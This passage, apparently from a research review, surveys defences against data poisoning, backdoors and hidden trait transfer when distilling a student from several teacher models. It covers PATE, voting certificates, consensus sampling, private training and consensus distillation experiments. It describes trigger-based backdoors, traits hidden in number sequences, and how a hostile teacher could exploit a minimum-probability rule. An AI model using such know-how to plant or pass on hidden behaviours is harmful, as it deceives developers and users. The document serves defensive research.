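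The experiment used the recorded votes of 250 teachers on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers, with a noise standard deviation of 40 votes. The attacker stayed within PATE's usual privacy budgets (an epsilon of 1.97 for the digits and 4.96 for the house numbers) and miscounted only 11% and 5% of the votes on average, respectively.

This does not breach differential privacy. An error of 11% is about 27 votes, so the reconstruction is far too imprecise to reveal how a single teacher voted. The attack also doesn't depend on using too much of the privacy budget. With 10,000 queries per image, more noise made the reconstruction more accurate, often at a lower epsilon. Without noise, the leading label would win every time and the attacker would learn nothing about the others.

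The recovered votes can contain information unrelated to the question. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, without giving them any data on education. Disagreement among the models was still a sign that the person had a PhD. In a test set where half the people had PhDs, 75% of those flagged by disagreement had one.

A student trained on a large voted corpus gets similar evidence. Each token reveals very little about any one teacher, but thousands of votes on similar prompts reveal the panel's overall tendencies, including any preference that most of its members share. PATE could block the attack by storing each answer and returning it when the question is repeated, but Wang and colleagues note that slightly altered questions would get around this. A developer who chooses the prompts can leave out exact duplicates but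 has to keep many similar ones, because the student needs them to learn the task.

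## Guarantees from voting without noise

A majority vote limits the influence of a few teachers even without noise. In the email example, one switched vote turns 80–20 into 79–21, and "spam" still wins. Researchers who study data poisoning have used this fact to build proofs that cover several bad teachers at once, without an epsilon that grows with their number. However, each proof is about particular outputs, while a student learns from thousands together.

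### Half the winning margin

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into disjoint parts, called shards, and train one model on each. A fixed function assigns each example to a shard based only on the example itself, so adding or deleting other examples cannot move it. The ensemble outputs the label with the most votes. Each added or deleted example affects one shard and therefore at most one vote. As in PATE, the proof allows that vote to change to any label.

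Suppose the leading label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. One switched vote can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. The answer is certain to survive m switched votes if

m ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2,

where t is 0 if the leader wins ties and 1 if it loses them. The largest such whole number m is the label's certificate. An 80–20 vote has a certificate of 30 if "spam" wins ties and 29 if it loses them. A 51–49 vote has a certificate of 1 or 0.

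No certificate can exceed half the number of models, so large certificates need many shards, which leave each model with less data. On 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models that were right only 77% of the time individually but 95.9% of the time when they voted. For half of the test images, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct if up to 448 training examples were added or deleted. With 3,000 models, that number rose to 509 and accuracy fell to 93.4%. On small colour photographs, which were much harder, 50 models reached 70.2% accuracy and a median certificate of 9, and 250 models did worse on both. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence could beat this one by more than a constant factor, if its conjecture about how much poison any learner can withstand is right.

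The result applies to inherited traits if each voter is a teacher, and the certificate then counts whole teachers. The developer computes it from the votes cast, without needing to know which teachers are bad. The other teachers must stay exactly as they were, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random seeds. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the certificates cover backdoors, provided the attacker has to poison training data to make the trigger work.

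If a developer scatters one supplier's examples over all the shards, that supplier can influence every vote. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to partition methods, arguing that a bad source may corrupt every example it contributes, so a limit on the number of corrupted examples doesn't capture the threat. Keeping each source's data in its own shard would limit each source's influence to one vote.

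### When certificates cover a student

If each of 10,000 labels has a certificate of at least m, no group of m teachers can change any of them. A student trained on those labels with the same random seed would be identical, whatever those m teachers were like. This guarantee is stronger than the one differential privacy gives.

A single narrow vote voids this guarantee, because the m teachers may then be able to choose that label, and the proof does not limit what a different label does to the student. If 500 two-way votes have certificates that are too small, the teachers might be able to choose among up to 2⁵⁰⁰ training sets.

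Dropping the close votes does not restore the guarantee, because bad teachers can still influence which inputs the student sees. If the developer keeps an input only when at least 70 of 100 teachers agree on its label, a single teacher can, by changing its vote, remove an input that had exactly 70 votes or admit one that had 69. A plain threshold does guarantee that, if ten of the 100 teachers are bad, at least 60 ordinary teachers chose every released label.

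### Certificates for generated text

Text is harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. If one token changes, the votes recorded for later tokens no longer apply, because they were based on different preceding text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies the first L tokens together. The teachers vote token by token, and the smallest certificate among those L tokens covers all of them. Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability.

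Many changes to a text are harmless, so the paper also defines validity, which means the text does not turn into a particular harmful one. Its algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, searches for the smallest number of votes that must change before a chosen token wins. Suppose 20 teachers cast nine votes for "dogs", eight for "cats" and three for "owls". One switched vote can make "cats" win, so "dogs" is not stable against even one bad teacher. For "owls" to win outright, five votes must switch. After four, "owls" has seven votes and the other two words share 13, so one of them still has at least seven.

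Ghitu and Wicker tested stability on three small language models, with one to four billion parameters. They trained 20 versions of each model, each on a twentieth of a public dataset of human preferences. On average, the certificate against one changed vote covered about the first six tokens of a reply. Against three changed votes it covered about three tokens, and against nine, less than one. Adding a run-off election between tokens raised the average for one changed vote to about eight tokens.

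The bad teachers must be the same for every prompt, which further limits their influence. A collective certificate uses this to bound the share of 100 prompts on which the output can change. It raised the share of first tokens known to be stable by at most nine percentage points.

Validity certificates appear to cover more tokens: 20 to 25 when one vote changes, and eight or nine when nine votes change. In a separate test, 500 models voted on which software tool an AI agent should call. The median certificate was 249 changed examples out of 50,000, just under the maximum of 250. These figures may be too high, because the published formula gives the number of votes the target ends up with when it should give the number that must change. For a 300–200 vote, it would give about 250, although switching 51 votes can overturn the result. The stability figures use Levine and Feizi's formula, which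 does not have this problem.

The vote also helped where no certificate applied. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data so that the words "What do you think?" would trigger mentions of a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time in the worst case for a single model, and the ensemble cut that to 5.7%. Part of the drop may have come from less training, because each member trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

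A stable stretch of six tokens is short even for a number sequence, which is about 30 tokens long. A developer could avoid the dependence between tokens by having teachers vote on the next word of a fixed public text. Each vote would then have its own certificate, but the teachers would no longer be writing the text.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that accepts or rejects whole outputs. It needs k models that can each generate outputs and compute the probability of any other model's output. The developer chooses s, the number of models that the guarantee treats as safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts.

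1. The method picks one of the k models at random and has it generate a complete output.
2. Every model computes its own probability of producing that output.
3. The method accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

Suppose s = 2 and three teachers give an output probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.90. The two smallest average 0.09 and all three average 0.36, so the method accepts the output, once generated, with probability 0.09 / 0.36, or 0.25. The chance that one attempt generates and accepts it is 0.36 × 0.25, or 0.09, which is the average for the first two teachers, so the third teacher's strong preference for the output doesn't raise it.

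In general, one attempt releases an output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values, and this is never more than the average for any chosen group of s teachers. Adding up over a set U of unsafe outputs and over R attempts gives

P(output in U) ≤ R · (average probability of U among the s safest teachers).

The bound holds for every set U, including sets that nobody can define, and it does not depend on how hostile the other k − s teachers are. To get a backdoor into the student, an attacker would need to plant it in more than k − s teachers.

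The drawback is that the method sometimes abstains. It does so with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of attempts. To compute Z, average the s smallest probabilities that the teachers assign to each possible output, then sum these averages over all outputs. Z is large when the teachers assign similar probabilities to the same outputs. If two of three teachers are safe and share 20% of their probability, Z is at least 0.1, so the abstention rate is at most 35% after ten attempts and 12% after twenty.

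More attempts also loosen the bound. If the safe teachers name owls in 12% of answers, five attempts give a limit of 60%, and nine give no limit at all. For a trait with a rate of 0.06%, the limit is still only 1.2% with twenty attempts. The factor R never needs to exceed 1/Z, so the bound is much tighter when the teachers agree closely.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator with 30 prompts. One of three sources hid a credit card number in each of its images. The method never returned one of these images, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. This was an easy case, because the hostile source was certain to produce its own image and the ordinary sources were very unlikely to. By contrast, an ordinary teacher might well have written the same number sequence as an owl-favouring teacher. In tests by Narang and colleagues, consensus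 sampling rarely abstained on subliminal data but kept more of the animal preference than their own token-by-token rule.

### The origin in copyright protection

Consensus sampling extends a method from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They wanted to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. They call a model p k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

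p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x),

where safe_C is a model trained without C. To build such a model, they train two models on separate halves of the data and make each output's probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If only one half contains a certain poem, the model trained on the other half is very unlikely to produce it, so the combined model is too. The value of k is at most −log₂ of the probability that the two models share.

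When Vyas and colleagues applied the rule to each token in language models with 350 million parameters, k averaged 0.228 bits per token. At that rate, k is about 7 bits for a 30-token sequence, so the sequence can be up to about 115 times as likely as under the safe model. This hardly matters for copyright, because the chance of reproducing a given 30-token passage by accident is around one in 2⁹⁷, given that the models' text carries about 3.2 bits of uncertainty per token. Traits lack this margin. If the safe model names owls 12% of the time, multiplying by 115 gives a bound above 100%, so the rule does not limit the trait.

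*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) describes near access-freeness as a relaxation of differential privacy that limits changes in only one direction. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that near access-freeness gives no guarantee over many prompts, and proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying.

### Comparison with differential privacy

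| | Partition aggregation | Targeted Partition Aggregation | Consensus sampling | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about honest teachers | They stay the same when the others change | They stay the same when the others change | At least s of them rarely produce the unsafe output | They stay the same when one teacher changes |
| What the bound covers | One label, or the student if every certificate is large enough | A stretch of one text | One output | Any student trained on the released data |
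| Effect of a long corpus | The narrowest vote sets the guarantee | The guarantee ends at the first token with too small a certificate | The permitted factor multiplies with every output | The privacy loss accumulates |
| Effect of disagreement | The certificate shrinks to zero | Certificates against particular tokens may survive | The method abstains more often | The noise decides more of the votes |

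None of the four methods removes a trait that all the teachers share. The three noiseless methods do better than differential privacy against a sizeable minority of bad teachers, because differential privacy's group privacy guarantee weakens with each additional bad teacher.

The row on long corpora matters most for a student model. Kalai and colleagues prove that each output leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits about the untrusted teachers, and warn that the leak accumulates over repeated calls. Even with R = 1, a corpus of 10,000 outputs could leak 10,000 bits, because the untrusted teachers still affect which prompts go unanswered.

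A developer could instead treat the whole corpus as one output. U would then be the set of corpora that produce owl-favouring students, and the bound would cover the student with a single factor of R. But the teachers would almost never agree on an entire corpus. In one simulation, Kalai and colleagues used two safe sources of 64 random bits, one producing ones 50% of the time and the other 52%. Over 64 bits, the two share about 87% of their probability. Over 10,000 bits they would share less than 5%, and over 300,000 bits less than one part in 10²⁶, so the method would always abstain.

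Guarantees from voting with noise also weaken as the corpus grows. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40, the privacy loss μ reaches about 3.5 after 10,000 votes, and the ceiling for the common trait is 99%. But μ grows only with the square root of the number of votes, and a developer with more teachers can add more noise to offset this growth.

### Faint differences across many tokens

When a trait is hidden in number sequences, a certificate has no harmful token or phrase to rule out, because no single sequence is unsafe. Kalai and colleagues' simulation shows the same difficulty. When a hostile source hid a single bit, the safe sources matched that bit about half the time anyway, so there was little basis for rejecting the output.

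In the earlier choice between 4 and 7, ordinary teachers choose 7 half the time and an owl-favouring teacher chooses it 55% of the time. If 100 teachers vote independently, without noise, and 4 wins ties, about 84% of the votes have a certificate of at least one teacher. The trait can still pass through the other 16%. Any one teacher decides the result about 8% of the time, so replacing an ordinary teacher with the owl-favouring one makes 7 win about 0.4 percentage points more often. Over 10,000 votes this adds about 40 sevens, which is within the range of chance. Over 300,000 votes it adds about 1,200, more than four times the standard deviation of that count.

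Copying a randomly chosen teacher's answer each time would add only 0.05 points. Voting suppresses answers that most ordinary teachers reject, but when they are evenly split, it gives one teacher more influence than a random draw would. Even such small shifts may matter. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* models a hidden trait as a push in the same direction in every training update, so the pushes add up while the effects of particular tasks cancel out.

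Consensus sampling also lets small differences through. With one owl-favouring teacher, two ordinary ones and s = 2, it outputs 7 about 51.3% of the time when it does not abstain, compared with 51.7% when picking a teacher at random. Setting s to 1, which amounts to the minimum rule from copyright protection, raises the figure to 52.6%. The owl-favouring teacher cannot raise the minimum for 7, but it lowers the minimum for 4, so rescaling the probabilities makes 7 more likely.

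Real signals may be more concentrated than this. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was under biased and neutral prompts. The five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of a sequence's total difference for an owl preference and 71% for malicious replies. It also cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that hidden traits pass mainly through positions where differently biased teachers choose different tokens. If the ordinary teachers agree with one another at those positions, a plain vote overrules the biased teacher completely. If they are split, the certificates are smallest at the positions that carry most of the trait.

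Hot PATE's shared random numbers could help with split votes. With two options, each shared draw sets a random cutoff, and every teacher whose probability for 7 exceeds it votes for 7. The majority therefore chooses 7 about as often as the teacher with the median probability would, and one extreme teacher can barely change the median. If the ordinary teachers' probabilities vary around 50% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, replacing one of the 100 teachers would change the outcome of roughly 5 votes in 10,000, even if the new teacher always voted for 7.

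## Experiments on backdoored image classifiers

Razmi and colleagues say they were the first to test PATE against a planted behaviour. They put backdoors into image classifiers, and PATE blocked the backdoors best with its noise switched off, which left it with no privacy guarantee.

The images were handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The attacker picks two of the ten classes at random, for example cats and trucks, then pastes a 4 by 4 pixel patch into the bottom right corner of half the cat images in the training data and relabels them "truck". A classifier trained on this data learns to label patched cats as trucks. The attack success rate is the share of patched cats in the test set that it mislabels this way. On the photographs, an undefended model had an attack success rate of 98.1% and classified 91.24% of ordinary images correctly. On the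 digits, the figures were 100% and 98.92%.

For PATE, Razmi and colleagues treated 10,000 of the 50,000 training photographs as public and divided the rest among 200 teachers. Both parts contained patched images. The student could learn the backdoor only if the teachers labelled enough of the patched public images as trucks. By default the teachers labelled all 10,000 public images, compared with 1,000 or fewer in the original PATE experiments. Razmi and colleagues chose the higher number because a small set of queries would leave out most of the patched images and make PATE look more effective than it is.

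### What each part of PATE contributed

The experiments varied one part of PATE at a time. The agreement threshold, which limits the student's training set to images whose leading label has enough votes, worked best by a wide margin. It lowered attack success and barely reduced accuracy. The best threshold was 180 of the 200 teachers for the photographs and 150 for the digits.

Using more teachers also lowered attack success, but it lowered accuracy too, because each teacher had fewer images to learn from. Asking the teachers about fewer images also lowered both.

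Noise stopped the attack only when a large amount was added in the step that picks the label, and that much noise cut accuracy sharply. Even with the noise set to 175, epsilon was 4 because the teachers answered 10,000 queries. If 175 is the standard deviation in votes, as is usual for PATE, a label with all 200 teachers' votes would beat the nine others only about 39% of the time. A student can average out some of these errors over thousands of images, but not all of them.

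The privacy guarantee cannot explain why PATE worked here. About 2,000 of the private photographs had a patch, so each teacher had about ten among its 200 training images. A guarantee against this attack would have to cover a change to all 200 teachers, and even at an epsilon of 1 per teacher, the group privacy bound for that many changes is too loose to rule out any outcome. The certificates for voting without noise don't apply either, since they hold only if most teachers are unchanged.

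Razmi and colleagues attribute the protection to disagreement among the teachers. Because each teacher had so few patched examples, the teachers did not reliably agree that a patched cat was a truck. The threshold then removed many of the patched images before the student trained on them.

### Backdoors in every teacher and in a few

If this explanation is right, the threshold would fail when all the teachers had learned the trigger well. With 20 teachers instead of 200, each would have about 100 patched images, and attack success did rise as the number of teachers fell. Language models that share a trait because they share a base model are closer to this case, since their votes would be unlikely to differ on that trait.

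Voting should work better against a trait that only a few teachers hold. Suppose all 2,000 patched images went to ten of the 200 teachers. A patched cat would then get at most ten votes for "truck". If the other 190 teachers recognised the cat, the image would pass a threshold of 180 votes with the correct label, and the student would learn to ignore the patch. Razmi and colleagues did not test this setup.

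*Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) describes a test of PATE in which a poisoned record reaches only one teacher. The test measured how easily an observer could detect the record, not whether a student picked up a bad behaviour. Poisoned records meant to sway the teacher on many queries at once did no better than simple mislabelled images.

A patch trigger also differs from a disposition such as favouring owls. A patched image of a cat still has a correct label, so any teacher that has not learned the trigger votes against the backdoor, and the resulting disagreement identifies the patched images. A disposition instead slightly changes the odds of many acceptable words. Teachers disagree about such words anyway, so there is no particular reason to expect a threshold to remove the ones that carry the trait.

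The choice of queries also affects whether the student inherits the backdoor. If the developer's public images came from a source the attacker could not reach, none would contain the patch, and the student could not learn to respond to it. Clean prompts protect language models less, since Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass to a student through unrelated data.

### Private training and label privacy

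Razmi and colleagues compared PATE with differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, and with two methods for label privacy. Label privacy is a weaker form of differential privacy in which neighbouring datasets differ only in one label, so the images are not protected. A backdoor of this kind depends on false labels, so adding noise to the labels might weaken the association between the patch and the target class.

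One of the label methods, LP-2ST, refines randomised response. It randomises the labels on part of the data and trains a first model on that part. That model shortlists likely classes for each remaining image, and the method randomises the image's label within the shortlist. The other method, ALIBI, adds Laplace noise to every label once, then uses Bayes' rule during training to estimate the original labels.

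The table shows the best accuracy each method reached on the photographs while keeping attack success at or below 1%. The attack here was weaker, with patches on 10% of one class instead of half.

| Method | Accuracy | Largest epsilon that stopped the attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE | 85.02% | No limit (no noise needed) | 220 seconds |
| Private training | 88.67% | 2 | 140 seconds |
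| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2 (labels only) | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 seconds |

PATE lost about six percentage points of accuracy compared with the undefended model, and none of that loss came from noise. It probably came from splitting the data among 200 teachers and giving the student at most 10,000 images. The attack was also easy for PATE to stop, since each teacher had only about two patched images. A developer who also wanted a privacy guarantee would have done better with private training, which was more accurate and had an epsilon of 2.

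That epsilon of 2 covers a change to one record, but the attack changed about 500. Group privacy multiplies epsilon by the number of changed records, giving about 1,000, so the guarantee did not rule out a successful attack on either private training or PATE. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives certificates for private training and partition voting against smaller attacks on the same two datasets. The attacker can change some training images and slightly alter the test image. Certifying private training this way requires the developer to train many models.

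Against the stronger attack, which put patches on half of the class, PATE without noise had the best combination of high accuracy and low attack success. With enough noise to meet an epsilon of 1, PATE's accuracy was low. At the same epsilon, LP-2ST kept 78% accuracy and reduced attack success to 39%. ALIBI lost accuracy about as fast as it lowered attack success.

The training curves suggest why private training helps. Without noise, the model fitted the patched images earlier than the clean ones. At an epsilon of 1, the privately trained model resisted fitting the patched images early in training. Razmi and colleagues therefore suggest stopping private training early, before the model overfits to them.

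Label privacy would do little to limit an inherited trait in ordinary distillation. It limits the influence of any one label, but when a single teacher produces all the training targets, replacing that teacher can change every label.

### Earlier disagreement about private training

Researchers had disagreed about whether private training stops poisoning, and Razmi and colleagues attribute this to differences in settings. In their own tests, the result depended on the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate and the clipping limit. Tightening the clipping limit sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

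In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tried to make small models misclassify particular test items, and found that success depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples. On a dataset of shopping records, a single poisoned example succeeded against 46.58% of the targets, and clipping alone reduced this to 9.33%. When the attacker could add several poisoned examples per target, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping limit, although the attacker needed 5.43 examples on average instead of 1.08. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7.14%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

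Many of the helpful settings gave no meaningful privacy, which is consistent with Oprea and Jagielski's later findings on clipping without noise. But several examples that change the model in the same way can together get around a clipping limit.

None of the attacks that Hong and colleagues tried to defend against used a trigger, although Razmi and colleagues cite this earlier work as discouraging evidence about backdoors. Hong and colleagues used a patch only to study gradients. Patched images produced unusually large gradients early in training, and the difference faded as the model learned the patch. A clipping limit would therefore reduce the influence of patched images mostly at the start of training.

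### Private training on text

Later tests used text instead of images. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of fewer than 0.5% of the training texts and gave those texts a false label. They tested nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of model. In six of them, clipping or noise brought attack success below 5% while accuracy fell by less than 5%.

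BERT, the largest of the three models, was harder to protect. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics, clipping alone and noise alone both left attack success above 99%, while using both lowered it to 44.5%. The combination left attack success at 33.9% on film reviews and 30.8% on a set of short questions. Adding noise to clipping helped here, unlike in some of the image experiments, but the noise was only 0.005 to 0.1 times the clipping limit, far too little for a useful epsilon.

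In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested private training at meaningful privacy levels on a larger language model, the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B. They trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted the meaningless word "cf" as a trigger at a random position in some of the 67,349 training records. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Poisoned records | Share of the data | No defence | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 1 |
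|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost completely stopped the attack at 67 records but did not stop it at all at 3,367. It lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at an epsilon of 8 and by up to 7.6 points at the stricter epsilon of 1, which gave little extra protection.

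Waheed and colleagues say the results follow the group privacy bound on poisoning. The results do match its general pattern, with protection weakening as the number of poisoned records grows. But for 67 records at an epsilon of 1, the bound lets the attack success rate grow by a factor of e^67, so it sets no effective limit. As in the image experiments, the model resisted the attack far better than the theory guarantees.

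If 20 teachers each write an equal part of a student's training data, each supplies 5% of it. In this experiment, record-level private training had no effect on a backdoor in 5% of the data. With 100 teachers, each supplies 1%, and at that share the training gave partial protection. The comparison with teachers is only approximate, because every poisoned record in the experiment contained the trigger and a false label, while a record with a hidden signal probably teaches the student much less.

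Once the attack was large, a simple filter called ONION did better than private training. ONION uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. It removed "cf" from every input and held attack success at around 8% or lower, whether there were six poisoned records or 3,367, while accuracy fell by roughly two points. This works because "cf" is visibly odd, unlike anything in the number sequences that transmit traits.

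### Privacy for a whole participant

Tests in federated learning, where the privacy unit can be a whole participant, are closer to the case of a bad teacher. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the attacker scaled the poisoned updates to stay just inside the clipping limit on each participant's update. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of 1,000 participants in a single round. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped it but also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

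*SparseFed* (2021) reports a similar trade-off. Strict clipping with added noise mostly stopped the attack but cut test accuracy by 20%, even though the noise was far too small to provide any differential privacy.

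## Experiments in which language models learn from several teachers

Narang and colleagues ran the most direct tests with teachers that write text together, using a method they call Multi-Source Consensus Distillation.

They consider a developer who buys datasets for the same task from several suppliers. Some datasets also teach an unwanted behaviour, either by accident or because the supplier poisoned them. The developer knows which supplier each example came from, but not which suppliers to trust. The method assumes that more datasets teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. It has three stages:

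1. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of one base model on each dataset. These copies are the teachers.
2. The teachers jointly write new answers to the prompts in the datasets. For each token, every teacher reads the prompt and the answer so far, a rule combines their probabilities, and the developer draws the next token from the result.
3. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new answers.

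As in PATE, the student learns only from the teachers' combined output, but the method adds no noise, and the experiments used two to eight teachers instead of hundreds. The method also reuses suppliers' prompts, so a supplier can influence the student through those as well.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* points out that the method does not stop a model from learning a hidden trait from any one dataset. This is true of the teachers, which keep any traits they learn. But the developer discards the teachers, so what matters is how much of each trait reaches the student.

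### Averaging dilutes a trait without blocking it

Suppose the base model gives "owl" a probability of 10%. Training raises this to 40% in teacher A and leaves it at 10% in teacher B. The average of the two teachers' probabilities is 25%, and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 20%. The geometric means for all tokens must then be rescaled to add up to 100%, which can only raise the 20%.

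Narang and colleagues proved a general version of this as a lemma about a student trained to stay close to two teachers. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which depends on the order of the two sets. In one order, the best student is the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, and in the other it is their rescaled geometric mean. If teacher A multiplies a token's probability by 1 + δ and teacher B leaves it unchanged, the ordinary average multiplies it by 1 + δ/2 and the geometric mean by at least √(1 + δ). Including B therefore reduces the increase but cannot cancel it.

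If only one of m teachers raises a token's probability, averaging the teachers' probabilities keeps 1/m of the increase. PMixED averages this way. Amin and colleagues instead average scores, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, apart from the clipping and the temperature. With 100 teachers, either kind of average leaves little of one teacher's effect on any single token, but with two or four teachers, averaging probabilities leaves a half or a quarter of it.

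### Two rules that let one teacher object

Narang and colleagues therefore tested two rules that require agreement. Let pᵢ(v) be the probability that teacher i gives to token v. The minimum rule gives each token the score

s(v) = minᵢ pᵢ(v)

and divides the scores by their sum. This is the token-level rule from copyright protection, extended to more than two models.

The base-relative rule instead looks for agreement about what training changed. If p₀(v) is the base model's probability, the score is

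- p₀(v) plus the smallest increase, if every teacher raised v;
- p₀(v) minus the smallest decrease, if every teacher lowered v;
- p₀(v) in all other cases.

The rule then rescales the scores in the same way. With two teachers, each score is the median of the base model's probability and the two teachers' probabilities.

The table applies both rules to three tokens, using probabilities from an example by Narang and colleagues.

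| | Cats | Owls | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Teacher 1 | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| Teacher 2 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Smaller of the two teachers' probabilities | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Minimum rule, after rescaling | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Base-relative rule | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Teacher 1 strongly favours owls. The teachers moved every token's probability in opposite directions, so the base-relative rule returns the base model's probabilities exactly. The minimum rule also removes most of the preference for owls, but it gives cats 38% when neither teacher gave them more than 15%. This happens because teacher 1 also cut dogs to 3%, and rescaling spreads the lost probability over the other tokens.

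A hostile teacher could exploit a rule that takes the smallest probability any teacher gives each answer and then rescales. Suppose three good teachers give a safe answer a probability of 99% and a harmful one 1%, while a fourth gives them 0.01% and 99.99%. The smallest probabilities are 0.01% for the safe answer and 1% for the harmful one, so after rescaling the harmful answer has a probability of 99%. The base-relative rule would resist this attack if the base model agreed with the good teachers. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers that adapt their data to a known rule.

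The base-relative rule can also suppress things the developer wants. In another of their examples, both teachers raise a token from 10%, one to 50% and the other to 38%, but they disagree about the other two tokens. The minimum rule gives the agreed token a probability of 100%, but the base-relative rule gives it only 30%. The base-relative rule also passes on any trait of the base model, since it returns to that model whenever the teachers disagree.

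### Hidden preferences for pandas and eagles

One experiment tested subliminal learning directly. Two datasets each taught the model to end every answer with a line beginning "Joke:", which served as the wanted behaviour because it is easy to count. Nobody scored the jokes themselves. Each dataset also contained number sequences that the base model, Qwen3-8B, had written under a hidden system prompt favouring pandas in one dataset and eagles in the other. A filter removed any sequence that named the animal.

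The two teachers then wrote 4,416 answers under the base-relative rule, and the student trained on all of them. It ended 86.17% of its test answers with the joke line, compared with 88.30% for the teachers' joint answers.

The student named pandas in 103 of 2,000 answers about favourite animals, and the base model did so in 92. The student named eagles in 352 of 1,800 answers, and the base model did so in 357. Narang and colleagues add up only the increases, so the student's excess of 0.55 percentage points comes entirely from the 11 extra panda answers, a difference well within the range of chance. The teachers' joint answers had an excess of 1.56 points, all from eagles.

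Two simpler methods kept more of the unwanted preferences, as did consensus sampling. The simpler methods were training a single model on the pooled datasets and merging the teachers by averaging their weight changes.

This is the best evidence so far that agreement among language models can stop a hidden trait from reaching a student. But it was a favourable case, because the teachers had different preferences and the base model, used as the fallback, had neither preference beyond its ordinary level. Wherever the teachers disagreed about a number, the base-relative rule largely restored the base model's odds, which probably removed most of the signal. The experiment did not include several teachers with the same hidden preference.

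The results were similar when the unwanted behaviour was visible. One teacher learned to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:", and both learned the joke line. Under the minimum rule, the student kept the joke line in 301 of 320 answers and never used either opening. In a small trial with eight teachers, each with its own opening, the minimum rule kept the joke line in 117 of 128 answers and again removed every opening. Requiring agreement among more teachers therefore remained practical, at least for a behaviour they had all learned.

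The base-relative rule also worked on models available to the researchers only through a commercial interface. They used system prompts to give copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6 a mild preference for pandas or eagles. Compared with the same model unprompted, single copies named their preferred animal 64 to 75 percentage points more often on GPT-3.5 and 34 to 41 points more often on Kimi. Combining two copies reduced the excess to 2.3 points on GPT-3.5 and 1.5 on Kimi. The minimum rule gave no answer to 30.5% of the animal questions on GPT-3.5 and 22% on Kimi, because the interfaces return only the most likely tokens and the two copies' lists sometimes had no tokens in common. No student trained on these answers, so the experiment tested only the combining step.

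### One, two or three teachers with bad medical advice

Another experiment varied the number of bad teachers. Each panel had four teachers, all fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The wanted skill was sorting commands to a voice assistant by intent, such as setting an alarm, and all four learned it from the same 1,122 commands. They also trained on the same 7,049 medical questions, with harmful answers for the bad teachers and sound answers for the good ones.

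The experiment also tested a looser quorum rule, which scores each token by the qth-largest of the probabilities the teachers give it. A token therefore scores highly only if at least q teachers support it. With four teachers, q = 4 is the same as the minimum rule. Narang and colleagues used q = 3.

The table shows how many of 80 answers to medical questions a language-model judge rated as bad advice. Only the pooled model and the student in the fourth row are single models trained on data. Merging combines the teachers' weights, and the other rows show the teachers' joint answers.

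| Method | One bad teacher | Two bad teachers | Three bad teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Merged weights | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Pooled training | 17 | 19 | 34 |

On their own, the bad teachers gave 39 to 46 bad answers, the good teachers two to five, and the base model one.

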